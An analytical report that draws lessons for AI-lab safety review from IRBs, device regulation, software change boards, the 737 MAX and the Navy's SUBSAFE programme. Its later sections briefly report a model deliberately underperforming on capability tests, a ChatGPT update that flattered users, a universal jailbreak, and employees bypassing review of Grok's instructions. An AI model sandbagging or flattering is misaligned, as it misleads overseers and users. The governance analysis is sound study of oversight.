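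The investigators approached three independent boards, meaning private boards outside the organisation doing the research. They chose these boards because the initial paperwork looked less burdensome than elsewhere, and a careless company might choose the same way. Two of the boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and the other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would mark incisions. A member of the second board later called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

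The remaining board approved the study unanimously and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, but nobody there checked the FDA's public database, which had no record of it. Nobody asked for the animal results either. The board required only one change, a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the board as Coast IRB, in Colorado.

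Three boards are too few to estimate how common such leniency is, but the fake company needed only one to approve. That amounts to the rule under which any one of three reviewers may approve, which did badly in the arithmetic of several reviewers. In the English verdicts, too, one randomly chosen committee had a 40 percent chance of refusing the herbal trial, but if the researchers could have tried three in turn, the chance that all three would refuse was only about 4 percent.

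None of the three American boards questioned the forged licence or the CV. Requiring all of them to approve would have kept the device away from patients, but it would not have shown that the surgeon did not exist. The investigators dealt with all three by email or fax. Kutz, who led GAO's special investigations, told Congress that a phone call, a meeting or a visit would have revealed the fraud.

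GAO also set up a fake board, which advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company that was already running trials of invasive surgery asked it to approve a new clinic as a test site, and five other companies enquired. GAO then used this board to obtain an "assurance" from HHS for the fake device company. An assurance is a research organisation's promise to follow the rules on human subjects, and organisations need one to receive federal research money. Three HHS employees were handling about 300 assurance applications and 300 board registrations a month, and did not check whether the information in them was true.

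HHS officials said the assurance did not meaningfully protect against this sort of manipulation. But staff at one of the boards that rejected the device told GAO that the company's assurance number had made it look credible. A lab with several layers of approval runs the same risk if higher-level reviewers treat a lower-level signature as evidence that somebody checked.

Coast IRB stopped taking new FDA-regulated studies after the test and later closed. By then it was the designated board on more than 70 assurances from real researchers and had approved trials for major drug companies. Public exposure can remove a lenient reviewer, but in this case the exposure required an undercover operation.

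GAO found that the share of research on certain investigational drugs reviewed by independent boards rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021, while mergers, some backed by private equity, reduced the number of these boards. Some policymakers worry that a board earning money from each review has a reason to please its customers. The two boards that saw through the device were also independent, so being paid for reviews does not always make a board lenient. A university's own board also has an interest in approving research, because the university wants the grant and the prestige.

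The choice of board matters more when one board reviews a trial for all its sites. When every hospital used its own board, a drug company could avoid a strict board only by giving up that hospital as a test site. The FDA's proposal, as DIA Global Forum describes it, would generally have sites rely on one board selected by the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. A sponsor that wanted an easy review would then need to find only one lenient board.

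An AI lab has fewer reviewers to choose from, but a team might still pick the colleague most likely to approve, or resubmit a refused change under another name. The lab could address this by having someone other than the team assign the reviewer and by showing the reviewer any earlier refusal. Anthropic's policy partly does this for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports by requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve them.

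### Deaths in approved studies

Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999 in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The university's board had approved the trial, and the FDA and a national advisory committee on gene therapy had also examined it. The FDA later found that the researchers had failed to promptly report some serious side effects in earlier participants. The most important warning came after both local and central reviewers had approved the plan, and it did not reach the people who could have stopped the trial.

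Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in 2001 after inhaling the drug hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. Reports published in the 1950s had linked the drug to lung damage, but the researcher's literature search missed them, and the local ethics board approved the study without them. A central board working from the same application would probably have made the same mistake. A board member who spent an hour searching a medical library might have prevented the mistake.

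Supervision can also fail after a study begins. Kutz described a 47-year-old man who died in 2002 during a trial of an antipsychotic drug in Texas, after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea, a rapid heartbeat and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the board had not made sure that participants learned of them. The lead researcher had also repeatedly handed control of the trial to a man with no US medical licence. The FDA concluded that the board had not adequately supervised the trial.

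All these people died in studies that a board had approved, so the cases can't be used to estimate how many deaths boards prevent. They do show that board members depend on the applicant's account of the evidence and seldom see what happens after they approve a study. Changing the number of boards would not fix either problem.

### What single review changed

When a single board reviews a study, every site gets the same decision. But two similar studies can still go to different boards and get different decisions, and the English committees' disagreements suggest this would happen often.

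The savings in time are harder to estimate. HHS says that board approval, contract negotiation and other requirements can delay a US trial's first enrolment by up to 13 months, but this figure does not separate the time spent on board approval from the time spent on contracts. Some boards also wait until the FDA's permission for a trial takes effect before they start reading the plan, and a single board could do the same. Gale and colleagues reported that the English committees in the premature babies exercise took considerably less than their 60-day target, so ethics review need not be slow. Contracts and budgets probably account for a good part of the American delay.

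One review takes less reading than 40, but some of the effort saved goes into coordination, because the sites must agree to rely on the outside board and send it information about local conditions. NIH supports SMART IRB, a national platform and standard agreement, to make this easier, and HHS was still planning to improve and expand it in 2026.

Nobody has shown whether single review protects participants better or worse than local review. GAO found in 2023 that neither the FDA nor the HHS office responsible for human research had assessed how well IRBs of any kind protect people. The agencies lacked validated measures, and the effect of IRBs is hard to isolate because they are only one of several safeguards. GAO recommended that the agencies find a way to assess IRBs' effectiveness, and HHS agreed. An HHS advisory committee spent much of a March 2023 meeting on the recommendation, according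 to PRIM&R (2023), an association for people who work in research ethics.

Researchers outside government have mostly studied how committees operate. In *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, 53 percent of the studies examined how committees were set up and run, 31 percent how they varied and 28 percent how long they took. Only 13 percent compared a committee's performance with existing standards or legislation, and a committee can meet all of these and still approve something dangerous.

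Inspections, which check compliance with the regulations, cannot fill the gap. The FDA carried out an average of 133 a year between 2010 and 2021, and the HHS office aims for three or four routine ones a year. The country has about 2,300 boards, so that is roughly one inspection a year for every 17 boards.

The case for the single IRB rests on the labour it saves, because HHS goes beyond the evidence when it writes that duplicate reviews bring participants no corresponding benefit. The benefit may well be small, since so much of the boards' effort goes into wording. But no one has measured it, and if a local board made a study safer by asking for a change, the statistics would show little trace of it.

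### The case for local knowledge

Defenders of local review point out that the safety of a study depends partly on where it takes place. A sound plan may be dangerous at a hospital without the equipment or staff to handle an emergency. Local laws can also differ. *Ethics review as a component of institutional approval*, written about a Canadian project across several hospitals, lists each institution's resources and each province's privacy laws among the things local reviewers check. It also reports the usual criticism that local review of such projects is slow and costly and has no discernible effect on patient safety.

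The GAO test is perhaps the best argument for local review, because a hospital's own board would have known that the surgeon did not exist. In the Texas trial, a colleague at the same site had a better chance than a distant board of noticing who was really in charge.

But local reviewers do not always use what they know. Hennepin Healthcare, in Minneapolis, ran studies in which paramedics gave people ketamine or another sedative without their consent, choosing the drug by the date rather than by clinical judgement. *The Hennepin Healthcare Forced Ketamine Studies, Excited Delirium, and Police Violence* describes the subjects as disproportionately from racial minorities, and many had a history of mental illness or addiction. The hospital's own board approved the studies, though it knew the hospital's patients better than most outside boards could have. The second study began in 2017 despite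 what critics call the disturbing outcome of the first, and the hospital suspended it in June 2018 after a public controversy. FDA inspectors later found serious failings, including in how the board had handled protections for vulnerable people.

Reviewers can also gather local facts without a full review at each site. The hospital can confirm that the surgeon is licensed and that the intensive care unit has a bed, while one central board decides whether the device is too risky to test on anyone. This seems the better division of work, as long as the hospital can refuse to take part and its objection reaches the central board. Otherwise, the study could continue at other sites without anyone there learning of the problem.

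In a lab, the people who built a system know which tools it can access and which tests they skipped. They can supply those facts and refuse to proceed even if someone else decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

A trial of an experimental drug or device cannot legally begin until an IRB approves it, and the researcher's employer cannot overrule a refusal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise. The record of IRBs therefore shows what happens when reviewers have binding power but limited information, and a lab's reviewers may be in the opposite position.

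Membership also differs between IRBs and labs. Each IRB must include a non-scientist and at least one person with no other tie to the institution, and must keep people with a conflict of interest out of the decision. The central reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic are all insiders. Disagreement among English committees might overstate how much reviewers in a lab would disagree, because colleagues who share an employer and a set of test results probably agree more often and may also make the same mistakes more often.

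An IRB judges a plan before the study has produced any data. Reviewers of a model release have the model itself and can run another test if the results look doubtful, so they ought to catch dangers that a plan would not reveal. IRB review is closer to the review of risky research, where reviewers must decide on a training run before the model exists.

The main argument for the single IRB also applies poorly to AI labs. When forty hospitals in one trial submit the same plan, 39 of the reviews repeat work. Teams in a lab are mostly changing different things, so a central body that took over the reviews of forty teams would have almost as much to read as the teams did.

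## Outcomes of central and delegated approval in other industries

Nobody has measured how much harm IRBs prevent, but other industries count at least some of their failures. Regulators record recalls of medical devices, software teams track changes that break their systems, and investigators study air crashes and lost submarines. In these industries, a central authority sometimes approves products itself and sometimes delegates approval to private certifiers or the maker's own staff. Nobody assigned products to either system at random, so every comparison has at least one rival explanation.

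### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

In the United States, one agency, the FDA, decides whether a new high-risk medical device may go on sale. In Europe, private, for-profit companies called notified bodies certify devices under the supervision of national authorities, as *Postmarket Surveillance of Medical Devices* explains.

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new cardiovascular, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received European approval between 2005 and 2010. They searched public databases for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. Of the 232 devices approved first in Europe, 62 (27 percent) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14 percent) approved first in the US. After adjustment for device type, company size, approval route and other differences,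 the European group had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.4 to 6.2, so the true ratio could be fairly modest or very large.

The European group includes 103 devices that had no US approval. The FDA may have refused some of them, which would support central review, but the makers of others may never have applied.

The order of approval could explain much of the gap. According to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, European approval came a median of three years earlier for devices that went through the FDA's strictest review. In that time, a maker could discover a device's faults from its use in European patients and fix them or abandon the device. In a press release, Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016), Hwang and colleagues similarly said that products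 introduced earlier in their development are more likely to cause harm. If so, Americans were safer because they waited, and any slow reviewer would have protected them equally well.

Devices also needed different evidence under the two systems. Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, explain that the FDA's strictest route was supposed to require clinical trials. A notified body could approve the same device after more limited tests showing that it worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The higher European rate may therefore reflect a lower standard of evidence, which a central agency could also have adopted.

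Europe has since raised the standard without centralising the decision. *Validation of CORE-MD PMS Support Tool* reports that new devices in the highest risk class have needed a clinical investigation since May 2021. Europe still has no central body to assess all devices, according to *MAPPING current decision-making pathways and reimbursement processes for high-risk medical devices*. Comparing European alert rates before and after 2021 would help separate the effect of the standard from the effect of who applies it.

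Recalls are also a poor measure of how well a review works. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* that, among 28,556 American devices, those that passed the FDA's strictest review had 2.7 times the recall rate of those that passed its lighter one. This is presumably because the FDA uses the strictest review for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, which are more likely to need a recall however good the review is. Hwang and colleagues adjusted for the approval route, which should remove part of this problem. A recall also requires somebody to notice the fault. The FDA collected 679 reports about one defibrillator lead without identifying a specific problem, and the recall came three years after approval.

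Studies with industry backing reached more favourable conclusions about Europe. In 2011 a consulting firm paid by AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, estimated that Europe had about 105 high-risk recalls between 2005 and 2009, similar to the American number. This comparison doesn't account for Europe having approved more devices, which would make its recall rate lower and favour Europe. The larger problem is that Europe had no central record of device failures. The consultants counted notices from a few countries and multiplied by 1.66 to cover the rest, and the countries may have had different thresholds for a recall.

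Ralph Jugo, a device consultant, looked at seven devices that the FDA rejected between 2002 and 2007. Five had European approval, and he found no reported safety problems with them in France, Germany or the United Kingdom. If all five were safe, the FDA's refusals were false alarms. But five is a small sample. Even if each device had the 27 percent chance of an alert that Hwang and colleagues found for devices approved first in Europe, there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing none.

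Kramer and colleagues concluded in 2012 that nobody could yet tell which system gave patients better results. The later comparison by Hwang and colleagues, which shares an author with that review, is evidence that American patients received safer devices. It is much weaker evidence that the devices were safer because one agency made the decision.

Because American approval is slower, some patients wait years for a device that would help them. Hwang told TCTMD that the delay may do less harm than it seems to, because other research suggests that European doctors make little use of a device until its trial results appear.

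The FDA has also tried delegation. A 1997 law lets makers of some lower-risk devices send an application to an accredited outside reviewer, which recommends a decision to the FDA. The law excludes the riskiest devices and any that sustain life or stay permanently in the body. *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program* (Miller, Blanks and Yagi, 2023) reports that the FDA often had to repeat these reviews, partly because their quality may have been low, which reduced the work that delegation saved. The share of applications using the programme fell from 9.3 percent in 2008 to 2.4 percent in 2020. In 2021 the FDA removed one of the ten accredited reviewers for misrepresenting the identity, qualifications and signature of its final reviewer.

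### Software changes that need outside approval

Many companies require a change advisory board, or a senior manager outside the team, to approve software changes. DORA, a research programme on how organisations build and run software, advises against this. According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, teams that need outside approval tend to deliver more slowly, and the researchers found no evidence that these teams have fewer failed changes.

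The evidence comes from surveys in which software workers describe their own organisation's practices and results, and researchers look for correlations between the two. The results include three measures of speed (how long a change takes to reach users, how often the team releases changes, and how quickly it restores service after a failure) and the *change fail rate*, which is the share of changes that cause a failure. In the surveys from 2014 to 2017, outside approval correlated with worse results on all three measures of speed but not with the change fail rate, according to a passage from the book *Accelerate* quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. Organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, a figure repeated in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

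DORA's explanation is that delay makes each release more dangerous. A team that has to wait for a board saves up its changes and releases them together, so more can go wrong at once and the cause is harder to find. Board members may also be too far from the work to understand what a change will do.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, since DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after their systems become unstable. If companies with fragile systems set up boards that brought their failure rates down to everyone else's level, a later survey would find no correlation between boards and failures, even though every board had worked. The surveys can't rule this out because they compare different organisations at a single point in time.

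The survey findings in Forrester's *The New Change Management* partly match DORA's. Sending every change to a board had no correlation with fewer failures or better availability, but effective change management correlated strongly with better availability. The problem may be sending a board every change, rather than central review of risky changes.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, examined about a million changes. Boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and some firms' boards rejected none in 2019, according to sysdesign-wiki, an online reference on software design. The high approval rate may mean that boards gave changes little scrutiny, but it may also mean that they asked for repairs before approving changes or that teams prepared more carefully because they expected a review. The regulator also found that firms making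 smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates, in a passage quoted by the software vendor Kosli. That fits DORA's explanation, although firms with simpler systems may find it easier both to release often and to avoid failures.

DORA recommends having a colleague review each change, rather than letting the programmer who wrote it approve it, along with automated tests and closer scrutiny for high-risk changes. It also keeps a role for the board in decisions that trade speed against business risk.

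These results may not hold for irreversible failures. When a software change breaks a website, the team can usually restore the previous version, so quick detection and repair can replace some of the checking before release. But quick repair helps much less after someone has stolen private data.

The change fail rate also gives every failure the same weight. In an invented example, a company makes 10,000 changes a year, of which 500 fail, one of them disastrously. A board that prevented only the disaster would lower the change fail rate from 5 percent to 4.99 percent, a difference no survey could detect. If reviewing each change cost $1,000 and an ordinary failure cost $10,000, the board would cost $10 million a year, and preventing half the ordinary failures would save only about $2.5 million. But if the disaster would cost $1 billion, even a 2 percent chance of preventing it would be worth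 $20 million. A board can therefore be well worth its cost for a few dangerous changes even if it wastes money on routine ones.

### Amazon's security reviewers inside product teams

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, combines local help with central approval. An independent security engineer must review every new service or feature and either approve or reject it. These reviews became a bottleneck as the number of products grew faster than the number of security engineers.

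AWS responded by training volunteers from the product teams as Security Guardians. A Guardian helps the team think through possible attacks during product design, and later checks that the design documents, test results and other evidence are complete. The team then submits the product to the central engineer. The product team is accountable for security throughout, but neither the team nor its Guardian can approve a launch alone.

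AWS reports that with Guardians, central reviewers found 22.5 percent fewer issues of medium or high severity and took 26.9 percent less time. The figures come from a blog post in which AWS encourages customers to set up similar programmes. The post does not give the number of reviews or explain how AWS chose the comparison group.

Fewer findings at the final review could mean that Guardians had removed flaws earlier, that teams with a volunteer already cared more about security, or that central reviewers searched less hard because they trusted the Guardian. The number of flaws found after launch would help distinguish these explanations, since it should fall only if the products became safer. The time saved is easier to believe, because a complete application takes less time to review. Since every case still goes to a central engineer, the programme doesn't test whether embedded reviewers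 could safely clear routine cases.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft model before it can carry passengers, but delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer. Boeing employees called authorised representatives check designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

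In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and most pilots did not know the software existed.

Democratic staff of a congressional committee spent 18 months investigating. Their report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes four cases in which Boeing's representatives failed to act for the FAA:

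- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing employees feared that calling it new would bring higher costs, more certification work and more pilot training.
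- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data. Boeing did not properly address them, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.
- In 2017 and 2018 Boeing delivered aircraft on which a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work. A representative knew this and did not inform the FAA.

The concerns raised in 2016 described what went wrong in both crashes. Someone with detailed knowledge of the aircraft had noticed the danger, as defenders of delegated review hope will happen. But the warning went to managers who wanted to keep the aircraft on schedule and never reached the agency that could have refused certification.

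The representatives had reason to stay quiet. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of those who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have been enough, because not every case broke them. For example, Boeing had no obligation to share the simulator result.

The FAA's own staff also lacked information that their colleagues or Boeing had. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to approve removing references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee blames both Boeing's concealment and poor communication between FAA offices, and says the agency asked too few questions.

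More central control might not have prevented the crashes, because an FAA with more inspectors but the same managers could have made the same decision. Managers had sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much, and 49 percent believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

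The case also involves a single disastrous aircraft and no comparison group, so it cannot show whether delegation causes more failures than central certification. Aviation had become much safer over the previous two decades, and critics have also blamed the airlines' maintenance and pilot training. The inquiry is much stronger evidence of how information can get lost between a manufacturer's employees and a regulator than of how often this happens.

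### The US Navy's submarine safety programme

The submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Investigators believe that a pipe joint failed and let water into the engine room. During the submarine's last stay in a shipyard, workers had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 joints of that type and found 14 percent below standard. At that rate, more than 400 of the joints would have been below standard, but the shipyard inspected only as many as it could without delaying the submarine.

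Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies that a submarine can keep water out and recover from flooding. It does not cover fire, weapons or the reactor, which other safety programmes handle. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, describes three independent groups at its headquarters:

- Programme managers run the construction and maintenance of submarines and are responsible for cost and schedule.
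- Technical authorities set the engineering standards and decide whether to allow an exception.
- A safety and quality office audits the work to check that it meets the standards.

Before a submarine goes to sea, its programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official in front of representatives of the other two groups. Any of them who sees a problem can stop the process until someone resolves it. A programme manager who is behind schedule therefore can't unilaterally relax a standard or declare the work compliant.

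The rules for evidence are equally strict. Workers must record and sign for what they did, and the Navy won't certify work without these records, even if the work is good. Auditors inspect a sample of the installed equipment as well as the paperwork, so they don't rely entirely on the builder's account.

SUBSAFE's record looks impressive. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, an average of one every three years. From 1963 to Sullivan's testimony in 2003, it lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 13. If losses had occurred independently at that constant rate, the chance of losing no more than one would have been below 1 in 10,000.

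Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but many things besides the approval system changed. The earlier period covers several generations of submarines, and the rate of loss may already have been falling. After the *Thresher* sank, the Navy also improved designs, construction, testing and operating procedures. Better pipes and a more reliable way to surface in an emergency might have prevented most of the later losses under any system of approval. Sullivan was the official in charge of the programme's technical requirements, not an outside evaluator.

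The timing makes it even harder to credit the separation into three groups for the Navy's safety record. The Navy had audited SUBSAFE work since 1963, but it did not make the safety and quality office an independent organisation until 1985, after 22 years without losing a certified submarine.

The new office soon proved useful in another way, when its audits found discrepancies. A senior review group then found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. No accident had revealed this. Independent auditors can find such problems before anyone dies, which is probably better evidence for separating them from the builders than the number of submarines lost.

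### When each arrangement did better

Local review did best with software, where most failures are small and teams can reverse them. Teams also learn from frequent failures which changes are risky. People who approve submarines or aircraft rarely get that feedback, so they need audits and tests to discover that their standards have slipped. For severe and irreversible harm, the device and submarine records support strict approval by people outside the project, though neither can be used to isolate the effect of central review.

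Reviewers' independence depended on more than their distance from the work. The Navy assigns each contractor a supervising authority that is close to the work but answers to the Navy, whereas Boeing's representatives answered to managers with a schedule to keep. Europe's notified bodies were outside the companies whose devices they certified, but they had commercial interests of their own. In software, a reviewer from the author's team faces the same deadline as the author, which matters less when both soon have to deal with the problems a bad change causes.

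Central reviewers also needed reliable information. The FAA had the power to refuse to certify the 737 MAX but did not learn what some of Boeing's staff knew. SUBSAFE requires the builder to produce evidence and sends auditors to check it. Amazon's Guardians help teams prepare evidence for an engineer who can still refuse the launch. None of these programmes lets local staff decide whether the central reviewer hears about a product at all.

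An AI lab can withdraw a faulty chatbot update from its own servers, so peer review and close monitoring may be enough if the harm is minor and appears quickly. But it can't withdraw published weights, and a model that helps someone build a weapon may do its damage before the lab detects it. The Navy's separation of builders, standard-setters and auditors suits those releases better than the software industry's reliance on quick repair.

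## Deciding which cases must go to the central body

A lab that reserves central review for its most dangerous cases needs a referral rule to identify them. That rule has its own miss rate, the share of dangerous cases it leaves with the teams.

Sending every case to the centre avoids these misses but overloads the panel. Suppose a panel catches 90 percent of the dangerous cases it sees when it reviews only referred cases, and 75 percent when it reviews everything. These figures, like those in this section's other worked examples, are invented. If the rule refers a share r of dangerous cases, the lab catches 0.90r of them with referral and 0.75 with full review. Referral catches more only if r exceeds 0.75/0.90, or about 83 percent. With a rule that refers 80 percent of dangerous cases, the lab would catch 72 percent of them, fewer than if the panel reviewed everything.

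This calculation assumes that the teams catch none of the dangers in the cases they keep. If they caught 30 percent of them, the break-even point would fall to 75 percent. But a team usually keeps a case because it believes the case is safe, so it will seldom find the danger. The panel's 90 percent catch rate can also mislead. If a rule refers only the obvious dangers, the panel's cases are easier, and its catch rate may rise as the rule gets worse.

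### What each trigger lets through

Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, is the easiest trigger to apply, because a lab knows roughly what it will be before training begins and a team can't easily dispute it. But it is only a loose guide to danger. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could "unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm", and its Preparedness Framework has no compute trigger. A compute rule also misses any change that needs no training, such as connecting an old model to new tools.

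OpenAI relies mainly on measured capability, which is a more direct sign of danger but depends on the tests. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that a US government testing centre saw GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, so a shorter test would have understated its ability. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its capabilities. A capability trigger would also tend to let through a model that becomes more harmful without becoming more capable, such as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

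A lab can instead refer every new kind of use to the central body, as OpenAI does with significant changes in the conditions of use. This works for uses the lab plans, but it misses uses customers invent, and it can miss a series of small features if none looks significant by itself.

Teams should have to refer every change in safeguards to the central panel, such as loosening a filter. The rule should also cover new attacks, which can weaken safeguards that nobody has changed. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards on many different requests. If an outsider discovers one after release, a rule limited to the lab's own changes will not send the model back to the panel.

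A questionnaire can easily cover all of this, but the team that wants to launch provides the answers. If the team hasn't thought of a danger, it will honestly answer that there isn't one. It can also learn which answers lead to referral and avoid giving them.

Combining triggers helps if they miss different cases. If two triggers each pick out 60 percent of dangerous cases independently, together they pick out 84 percent, barely above the break-even point. A third raises this to about 94 percent. But if each trigger also refers 10 percent of safe cases, a lab with 10 dangerous and 190 safe cases a year would send about 61 of the 200 to its panel using all three, and the extra load would eventually lower the panel's catch rate. The triggers may also miss the same cases. For example, triggers based on training compute, measured capability and new uses would all miss a rewrite of one sentence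 in a chatbot's instructions.

### Meta's automated risk review

For years, Meta's product teams needed approval from human risk assessors before sending an update to billions of users. The assessors considered privacy, harm to minors and the spread of misleading or toxic content on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported internal documents showing that the company would soon automate up to 90 percent of these assessments.

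Under the new process, a team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, including those that involve new risks or on which the team wants more feedback. But the product team decides whether a project gets human review, so it largely controls the referral rule as well as the questionnaire answers.

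Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and keeping human expertise for "novel and complex issues". The documents showed it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't primarily evaluate them on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". By contrast, Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought a company that wants both speed and quality needs to use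 more AI, as long as people check the system. Meta told its critics that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed.

Sending only 10 percent of cases to human reviewers can work if those cases include nearly all the dangerous ones. For that tenth to include 83 percent of the dangerous cases, a referred case must be 45 times as likely to be dangerous as an unreferred one. That is possible if most updates are trivial, and the required ratio is lower because the automated system will catch some dangers itself. But it is still a demanding standard for a rule that depends on a team's description of its own project.

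In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, mostly held by people who reviewed projects for privacy and integrity, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, told staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". By March 2026 the automated system was also filling in parts of the paperwork and scanning product proposals for problems. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) says that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and that in most cases AI makes a first pass while experts check for accuracy and concentrate on novel problems. Protti reported earlier detection of risks but gave no figures for dangerous cases caught or for decisions that experts overturned. Automatic form-filling may weaken the questionnaire, because an AI system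 that misdescribes a project could then approve its own mistaken description.

Meta launched an AI agent called Muse in September 2026. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) revealed that by November, employees were complaining in internal posts that Muse had sent them bank balances that were not theirs and had read messages from the encrypted service Signal. One employee found that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones. These incidents are weak evidence against automated review, since Meta may well have sent such an important product to human reviewers. But a questionnaire can easily leave out a detail like a default permission.

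### The changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions it receives with each user's message. In February 2025, users, who could read the prompt, noticed that it contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said in a post that an employee had added the instruction "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also said that code reviewers had missed the change (eWeek). xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

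On May 14 another change led Grok to bring up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. This time xAI said that someone had circumvented its code review for prompts (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). According to The Decoder, the company promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its review so that no employee could change them alone, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

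Less than eight weeks later, Grok posted what xAI called "horrific" content. According to xAI's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to other code on July 7 had brought back outdated instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X. The company then removed the old code and restructured the system.

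The controls promised in May mainly covered employees editing the prompt. In July the instructions arrived through a different piece of code, so a reviewer of prompt edits might never have seen them. A better rule would require comparing all the text that reaches the model before and after an update, and referring any difference in its instructions to the central body, whichever file it came from. Software can make that comparison, so the rule wouldn't depend on someone recognising a relevant change.

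Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a bad instruction, but only once it is in use. Publishing them also can't settle whether a deliberate change is wise. In July, users accused Grok of a rightward tilt after xAI told it to assume that some media information was biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

None of these incidents came close to severe harm as OpenAI defines it, but an unreviewed edit could just as easily delete an instruction not to help with weapons. A team can also deliberately bypass a referral rule, as Microsoft reportedly did when it tested a version of Bing in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI.

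### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Even when a case reaches the central body, someone has to decide which category it belongs to. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. For large-scale use of such models by staff, the Preparedness Framework lists safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had deployed the model without these safeguards. That could have broken a California law, SB 53, which requires large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the critics had misread it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company said the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy,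 the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI's tests and expert judgement, including that of the Safety Advisory Group, indicated that the model lacked this ability.

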